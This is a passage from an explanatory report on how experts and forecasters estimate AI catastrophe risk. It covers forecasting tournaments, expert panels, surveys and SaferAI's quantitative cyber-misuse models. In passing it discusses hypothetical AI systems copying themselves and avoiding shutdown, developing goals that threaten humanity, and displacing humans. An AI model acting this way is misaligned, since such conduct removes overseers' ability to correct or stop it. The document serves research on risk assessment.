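| Separating proponents from evaluators | Mostly expected |
| Nominations from rival parties and records of refusals | Mostly expected |

The last three features are useful even if they do not improve accuracy, because they let a reader see who took part, which models the panel considered and why it gave one more weight than another. The reader can then challenge a particular choice.

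Severe earthquakes are too rare to check the hazard procedure's estimates against outcomes. Regulators could instead ask two panels to assess the same site separately, and check how much the results depend on who took part. The Livermore and utility-funded studies provided an unplanned test of this kind, and their results differed by large factors at many sites. If two panels using the SSHAC procedure agreed, that would show that its results are repeatable, but both panels could still be wrong if they relied on the same incomplete earthquake catalogue.

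## What experts and forecasters say about AI catastrophe

Researchers have asked several thousand people how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, and their answers differ enormously. In one panel, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly. In another, the experts' average estimate for a single type of AI risk over nearly the same period was 21.5%. Some of this gap comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from what the organisers counted as a catastrophe, how they pooled the answers and whom they recruited.

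### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that works with Tetlock, tried to bring experts and superforecasters to a shared estimate. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Probably 89 of them were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, seems to swap these two numbers, since it lists 80 superforecasters but 88 answered the questions on AI. About 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists.

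Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so for those it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

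The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median probabilities for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
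| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction from AI was about eight times as high. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by then, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

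Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be very hard. They said that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and that people would defend themselves. Others pointed to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and AI systems that improve themselves, and added that an attempt might need to succeed only once.

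Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasion. The participants who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassing feedback is far off. But the difference between the short- and long-range forecasts has a more innocent explanation, because someone who thinks that only much more advanced AI could kill people should also expect little danger at first and a great deal later. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way.

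Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, blamed the tournament's format for leaving little time for the main disputes about AI. In an account that Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey recalls that there were 59 questions and that the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he found no way to make them look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, but he met only a small fraction of the participants and may have missed the specialists.

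Alexander also considered whether the rewards had pushed forecasters towards low estimates, since nobody can collect a prize after extinction. He thought this unlikely, because most of the money depended on other things.

The two groups did not disagree mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

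Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. A forecaster can think, without contradiction, that a risk is small and that too few people are working on it.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Forecasters with better reciprocal scores seemed to give lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all the AI experts. The best-scoring superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than superforecasters as a whole, though the difference for catastrophe was small (1.82% against 2.13%).

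Hadshar writes that these results would justify giving the lower estimates more weight if reciprocal scores correlate with long-range accuracy. Some evidence links the scores to short-range accuracy, but nobody has been able to test whether the link holds over decades.

The way superforecasters earned their higher scores is a reason to doubt that their own estimates were more accurate. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' estimates. They scored higher because they better predicted the estimates of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. If twelve engineers all rely on one faulty flood study, an engineer who knows this can predict the others' estimates almost perfectly and get the top score, although her own estimate is as wrong as theirs.

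Reciprocal scoring also penalises unusual views more than it should. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% and assumes that others partly share her view will predict their answers badly, whether or not she is right about AI. The most worried participants overestimated others' worry, so the scoring method creates some association between high risk estimates and low scores.

### Why two small groups could not agree

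In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. This kind of joint project between opponents is called an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by the institute's Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

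The question was about an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion accounted for little of even this small change in estimates. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

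Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the sceptical and concerned groups had simply misunderstood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

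They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

These disagreements came from different starting points, neither of which is a forecast that can be scored for accuracy. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants began from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

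The groups were closer on a broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The figures of 20% and 0.12% therefore don't show how far the dispute is about dates and definitions. The organisers also asked about an event that would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for the 20% and 0.12% figures.

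The participants searched for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

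Even a good crux achieves little, because each person's current estimate already averages what she would believe if the evaluators found such abilities and what she would believe if they did not. Suppose both sides give the discovery a 20% chance. A concerned participant at 25% would go to 40% if it happened and 21.25% if it did not, while a sceptic at 1% would go to 5% or zero. The gap would then be 35 points with a 20% chance and 21.25 points with an 80% chance. The average is 24 points, the same as today. Unless the answer could make the two sides swap places, it narrows the gap on average only if they also disagree about how likely the discovery is.

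Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. This is reasonable for each person, but it makes the members of a group less independent. The recruitment may also have reduced independence. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who also share a community and a way of working. The project therefore compared two schools of thought, and its 22 participants may have provided much less evidence than 22 independent people would have.

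### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI had improved much faster than either group expected. For four measures of progress, the participants had given these average probabilities to the results that occurred:

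| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are only weak support for the experts on AI risk, because they largely reflect one development, the rapid improvement of large language models. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities would show that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. Counting them as a single surprise of average size reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1. Even this smaller ratio concerns who understood the pace of progress, but the experts and superforecasters disagree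 mostly about what powerful AI would do.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists in both fields tend to expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

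Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

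The rule of predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then did not happen, so its score doesn't make it a reliable guide to rare disasters.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Pooling therefore helped much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. For long-run AI risk, though, the pooled estimate depends heavily on how many people from each group are included. A single median across all 118 people who answered the catastrophe question would be closer to the superforecasters' 2.13% than to the experts' 12%, because there were almost three times as many superforecasters. If the institute had recruited the groups in the opposite proportion, the same opinions would have produced a much higher estimate.

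### Weighting by track record

Accuracy on the early questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each of the risks by 2100. The institute had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust.

This undermines performance weighting as a way to settle the dispute. Suppose an analyst gives each participant a weight w, based on accuracy, and averages their risk estimates x. Then

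weighted average = simple average + Cov(w, x) / w̄

where w̄ is the mean weight and Cov(w, x) is the covariance between weights and estimates. If accuracy has no relationship to the estimates, the covariance is about zero and the weighted average is about the same as the simple one. The analyst has done a good deal of extra work and still does not know whether to believe the people who say 2% or the people who say 12%.

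Forecasting skill could still matter for judging long-run risk, despite this result. Nearly all the participants were experts or superforecasters, so their accuracy may have varied too little for a relationship to appear. Several of the 38 questions also depended on the same developments, which makes each person's score less reliable than a score based on 38 independent questions.

The choice of score also affects the estimate. An analyst who selected AI experts by their reciprocal scores would lower the group's estimate of catastrophe from 12% to 3%, but the experts' short-run accuracy would give her little reason to change it. The classical model would not resolve this conflict, because it also relies on skill carrying over from one kind of question to another.

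More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. These results will test forecasts over eight years, which is much closer to the periods that matter for policy but still far short of 2100.

### Two panels with very different answers

Two later projects asked experts about catastrophe by 2030. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it as a panel of 339 experts who make precise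 forecasts about AI every month. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public. Its ninth set of questions, or wave, covered major risks, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers.

| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP, wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years |
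| Assumption | No additional measures against AI risks | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Pooling rule | Mean | Median |
| Experts' probability by 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; 21.5% for the highest | 0.08% with slow progress; 1% with rapid progress |

The definitions account for much of the difference. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 800 times the number of deaths needed to qualify in the Delphi study. An event could also qualify there without killing anyone if it caused $100 billion in losses, which is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year.

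LEAP's panel gave much higher probabilities for a lower threshold of harm. In the same wave, it estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the superforecasters' was 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is inside the range of the Delphi results for single risks. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. But LEAP's experts were clearly not dismissing AI risk when they gave 0.08% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

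Losses from ordinary crime may soon reach the financial threshold. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly, and gave a one in four chance of at least $93 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set their threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some harms already exceeded that amount. They also concede that the kinds of harm they list may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

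#### Means and ways of answering

Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. With such disagreement, the mean can be far above most of the panel's estimates, as with the five dam experts.

The form of the question may also have raised the answers. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no opinion who divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest results in the study. An expert who agreed with LEAP's estimate of 0.08% would have had to give catastrophe less than a tenth of a point. The effect of this format is uncertain, but Saeri and colleagues could test it by asking a new group directly for the probability of a catastrophe.

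Readers also cannot add up the 24 risks to get an overall probability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the same events would trigger most of them, the combined chance might not be much higher than the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn against inferring it. Their categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

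#### Conditions

Both studies' estimates depend on an assumption. The Delphi experts assumed that governments and companies would continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. When they assumed cost-effective measures instead, the mean estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. The scenario's description was brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

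LEAP's experts estimated the risk of catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. An overall estimate also requires the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 10% chance and slow progress a 90% chance, the risk by 2030 would be about 0.17%. If the two were equally likely, it would be 0.54%. These calculations leave out LEAP's middle scenario, which would require a further estimate.

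When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress, but mistakenly reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. These are different quantities. A person who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose the first scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 60% chance that everybody will choose it. Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected the post and the report, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

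#### Recruitment

The Delphi study required experts to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and from other participants' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. The response rate for this group is unknown because no one knows how many people saw those invitations.

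People who have built a career on AI risk and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other AI experts. The experts rated only risks within their own specialisms, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Someone who studies the concentration of power may have chosen the subject because she thinks it dangerous, but she may also know the most about it, so an analyst cannot simply discount her concern as bias. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters.

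LEAP's organisers selected a standing panel, which prevents people from joining because a particular question alarms them, but the choice of members still affects the result. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote both the LEAP paper and the essay arguing that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable for policy, so at least one known sceptic helped to produce the paper. But the institute that runs LEAP also ran the 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration, so similar answers from superforecasters in all three would not be three independent results.

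#### How the numbers travel

Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A takeaway on MIT's website *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* obscures this distinction by saying that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, although the sentence below it attributes the judgment to the experts. The paper similarly simplifies an earlier result by giving the 2022 tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the paper omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

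### What repeated questions add

LEAP can show how the same people change their minds. Its eighth wave repeated a question from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the same panellists answer both times, a difference between the two sets of answers cannot come from recruiting different people. Other waves cover single steps in the argument about risk. Some experts believe that AI will speed up the development of better AI until its capabilities explode, and the fourth wave included forecasting questions about this mechanism, as described in the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

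The experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't show they underestimated the risk. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts' median estimate for 2030 was more than 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, which suggests that faster progress would raise their estimates. But experts who were wrong about speed might also have been wrong about how society would respond.

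Wave 9 also showed that whether a forecast counts as correct can depend heavily on the exact wording of the outcome. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already public, so a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to intervene early got no credit.

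The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 with rapid progress, compared with 85 years with slow progress. The same panel also associates rapid progress with much greater danger, so quoting only one of these forecasts gives a misleading picture of its views.

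### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. A majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

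The organisers used four versions of this question and gave two to each participant. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median was below 10% for one version and at least 10% for another. A journalist could truthfully report either result as the view of the typical AI researcher.

Some wording effects are illogical. In the 2022 edition, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, even though the more specific event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may have contributed to the gap, but naming a concrete cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine.

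Questions about timing show a larger effect. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the second was 48 years earlier. Respondents had evidently revised their forecasts in response to recent progress, but the size of the revision depended on the question.

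A stable average can hide changes of mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a different team questioned 296 researchers. Newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that researchers had given in 2016. But people who answered both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Surveying only new people each time would have missed this shift, which is a good argument for panels such as LEAP.

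#### Who does not answer

A survey with a 15% response rate reveals little about the whole field unless the other 85% hold similar views. Suppose worried researchers answer 20% of the time and the rest answer 12% of the time. If 37.5% of the field is worried, the overall response rate will be 15% and exactly half the respondents will be worried. A modest difference in willingness to answer can therefore turn a minority into half the sample. The survey could also understate worry if researchers who dislike hype are more likely to respond in order to correct it.

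If AI Impacts contacted ten times as many people for its survey and the same types of people answered, the margin of error would shrink but the bias from nonresponse would stay the same. It could learn more by following up with a small random sample of people who had not replied and comparing their answers with those it already had.

The surveys also leave out engineers who do not publish and most people who study institutions, war or public health. The latter may know more than a machine-learning researcher about whether an AI system could kill a tenth of humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled machine-learning experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more inclined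 to learn about them. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by simply asking each person once, but they could by giving a random half of a sample the main arguments and objections before asking for an estimate.

### Quoting famous people

Articles about AI often list a few prominent people's estimates of the probability that AI will end very badly, informally called p(doom). These lists are samples of opinion, but their compilers usually don't explain how they chose the names. Even a random sample of five people would be too small to be useful. If 45% of a field put the risk at 10% or more, people with that view would still be the majority in about 41% of such samples.

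Real lists of expert quotations are not random samples of the field. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers think doom is more likely than not, another 50 think it practically impossible, and the other 900 are somewhere in between. If journalists are ten times as likely to quote someone with an extreme view, the 100 researchers with extreme views will supply about 53% of the quotations. Readers will get the impression of a field divided into two camps, even though 90% of researchers belong to neither. Tetlock's finding that the media favour overconfident experts is another reason to expect this kind of distortion.

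Hadshar collects some of the better-documented estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI. They come from individuals, a funder, a conference survey and Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast:

| Source | Probability | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10% | 2120 |
| Future Fund, a grant-maker | 5.8% | 2070 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% | 2070 |
| Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's survey | 5% | 2100 |
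| Metaculus | 1.9% | 2100 |
| James Fodor | 0.0005% | 2120 |

The mean is 4.6% and the median 5%, close to the results of the larger surveys, but this agreement depends on how the estimates are averaged and whose are included. The geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, and removing Fodor's estimate raises it more than fourfold, to 4.9%. The entries also cover periods that differ by up to 50 years. Ord's figure includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which is broader than extinction. Definitions can matter even within one person's views. Carlsmith's reasoning implies a probability of about 14% for a lesser catastrophe with damage on the order of a trillion dollars.

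Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where they had years to influence one another. Their estimates may be good, but because they developed their arguments together, their three estimates are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

People also adjust their public estimates after seeing other people's. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but after reading the results of the 2022 tournament, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had moved to 20–25%, which was as low as he could honestly go. His new number already includes some of the tournament's evidence, so averaging it with the tournament's medians counts that evidence twice. Alexander saw this danger and mentioned that people can reduce it by acting on a compromise with expert opinion while keeping a separate record of what they would have thought without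 it.

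## How expert judgment enters models of AI risk

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from the misuse of AI at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Their totals do not reveal what they disagree about. An analyst can find out by splitting the scenario into steps, asking for the probability of each step and calculating the total from the answers. A simple version has three steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

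If the first expert puts the three steps at 50%, 2% and 10%, her estimates multiply to 0.1%. The second may agree about the first and last steps but put the second step, misuse, at 20%. They then know they disagree about how many people would misuse AI, and can look for evidence on that.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to break a reactor accident down into smaller failures that engineers could estimate separately, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI without major changes, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system with so many uses.

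Analysts can also make a step conditional on a test result. Murray and colleagues describe work on biological risk in which Righetti asks how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Researchers could test part of that condition in a controlled study, so the expert has to judge only the consequence. The starting risk remains hard to estimate. The absence of such attacks sets only a loose upper limit, since even with an annual risk of 6%, there would be about a 5% chance of going 50 years without an attack.

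### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, has applied this approach to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each covering one kind of attacker, target and attack. Every model calculates

expected annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per successful attack

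If 100 gangs each launch 20 attacks a year, and 5% of those attacks succeed and cost the victim $1 million each, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, attacks per gang to 30, the success rate to 8% and the damage per successful attack to $1.1 million, the expected total rises to about $317 million a year, although no single factor has doubled.

The team first estimated a baseline, which is the damage attackers would do without real help from AI. It used crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers mostly publicise their successes and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

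To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives attackers pursue, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds.

The team then used two benchmarks, or standard tests, to link the steps to AI's abilities. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. Experts then estimated each factor in the model, assuming that a given task was the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to answer the IDEA protocol's four questions 50 times, then revise the answers after a discussion.

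No data connect solving a puzzle with succeeding in a real attack, so this link depends entirely on judgment. The link is weakest for steps that involve deceiving people. The team found no suitable benchmark for those steps and used the same two benchmarks.

Finally, a computer simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of the expected annual damage. The team ran the simulation for the best AI of October 2025 and for a future AI that could solve every task. The table shows the direction of the change from the baseline with the 2025 systems:

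| Attack | Attacker's skill (1–5) | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Largest rise |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | 2 | Rise |
| Stealing login details to sell | 2 | Rise |
| Overloading websites with traffic | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Rise |
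| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Rise |
| Espionage by a leading state | 5 | Fall |

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small firms. The estimates for the other eight came from a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team prompted it to answer as five invented experts, and a single human expert checked the results for implausible values.

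The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may reflect real uncertainty about advanced AI, but quantities also have more room to vary, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

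Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation does not prove overconfidence, because an expert with evidence the others lack has good reason to give an unusual answer and a narrow range.

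The team compared the personas with the human experts on the ransomware model. The personas' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so an estimator who halves the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage reduces the total to an eighth. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the personas'.

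The two falls in the table also seem to be partly a result of the method. The language model's written reasons included the possibility that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the model also tended to replace lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of damage and a 10% chance of causing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. An estimator who raises the typical damage to $2 million but leaves out the rare large loss reduces the average to $2 million, so AI appears to have made the attack less harmful.

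### How an error spreads through the steps

When a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, doubling one of them doubles the product. If ten factors are each off by about 20% in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. If an expert overestimates AI in general and makes all ten factors 20% too high, the product is more than six times too high. Splitting a question into steps therefore protects against random mistakes much better than against a mistaken view that affects every step.

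SaferAI's simulation draws all the factors in each run from the same expert, which preserves the relationships among that expert's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave three factors unchanged and another thinks it will triple each of them. Multiplying each expert's factors gives totals of 1 and 27 times the baseline, which average 14. If the analyst instead averaged the experts' answers for each factor before multiplying, she would double all three factors, which neither expert predicts, and get 8 times the baseline.

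However, a single high estimate can dominate the average of the totals, as the 40% estimate did for the dam. In the human experts' results, the average was above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of high values must have raised it substantially. Publishing the result with each expert left out in turn would show whether those values came from one person.

#### Steps that are not independent

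Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the potential victims have weak security while the rest have strong security. Each step succeeds 90% of the time against a weak victim and 30% of the time against a strong one, so the average success rate for each step is 60%. An analyst who treats the steps as independent calculates 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The true success rate is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%. The first calculation is too low because an attacker who has completed one step is probably facing a weak victim, which makes the next step more likely to succeed.

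AI creates the same kind of dependence, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that published estimates tend to overlook dependence. Accounting for it fully is laborious because the number of pairs of factors grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five factors to 45 with ten.

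SaferAI partly addresses the problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the correct answers would rise from 60% for the first step to about 89% for the last. But an expert must consider only the attacks that reached that step, and may instead give the success rate for attacks in general.

Assuming independence can make the risk look too large as well as too small. Suppose an attacker needs only one of two methods to work, and each works half the time. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one works is 75%. If the same defence stops both, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. An analyst therefore has to know which steps an attack requires and which are alternatives before she can tell whether ignoring dependence has made her estimate too high or too low.

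### Language models as a Delphi panel

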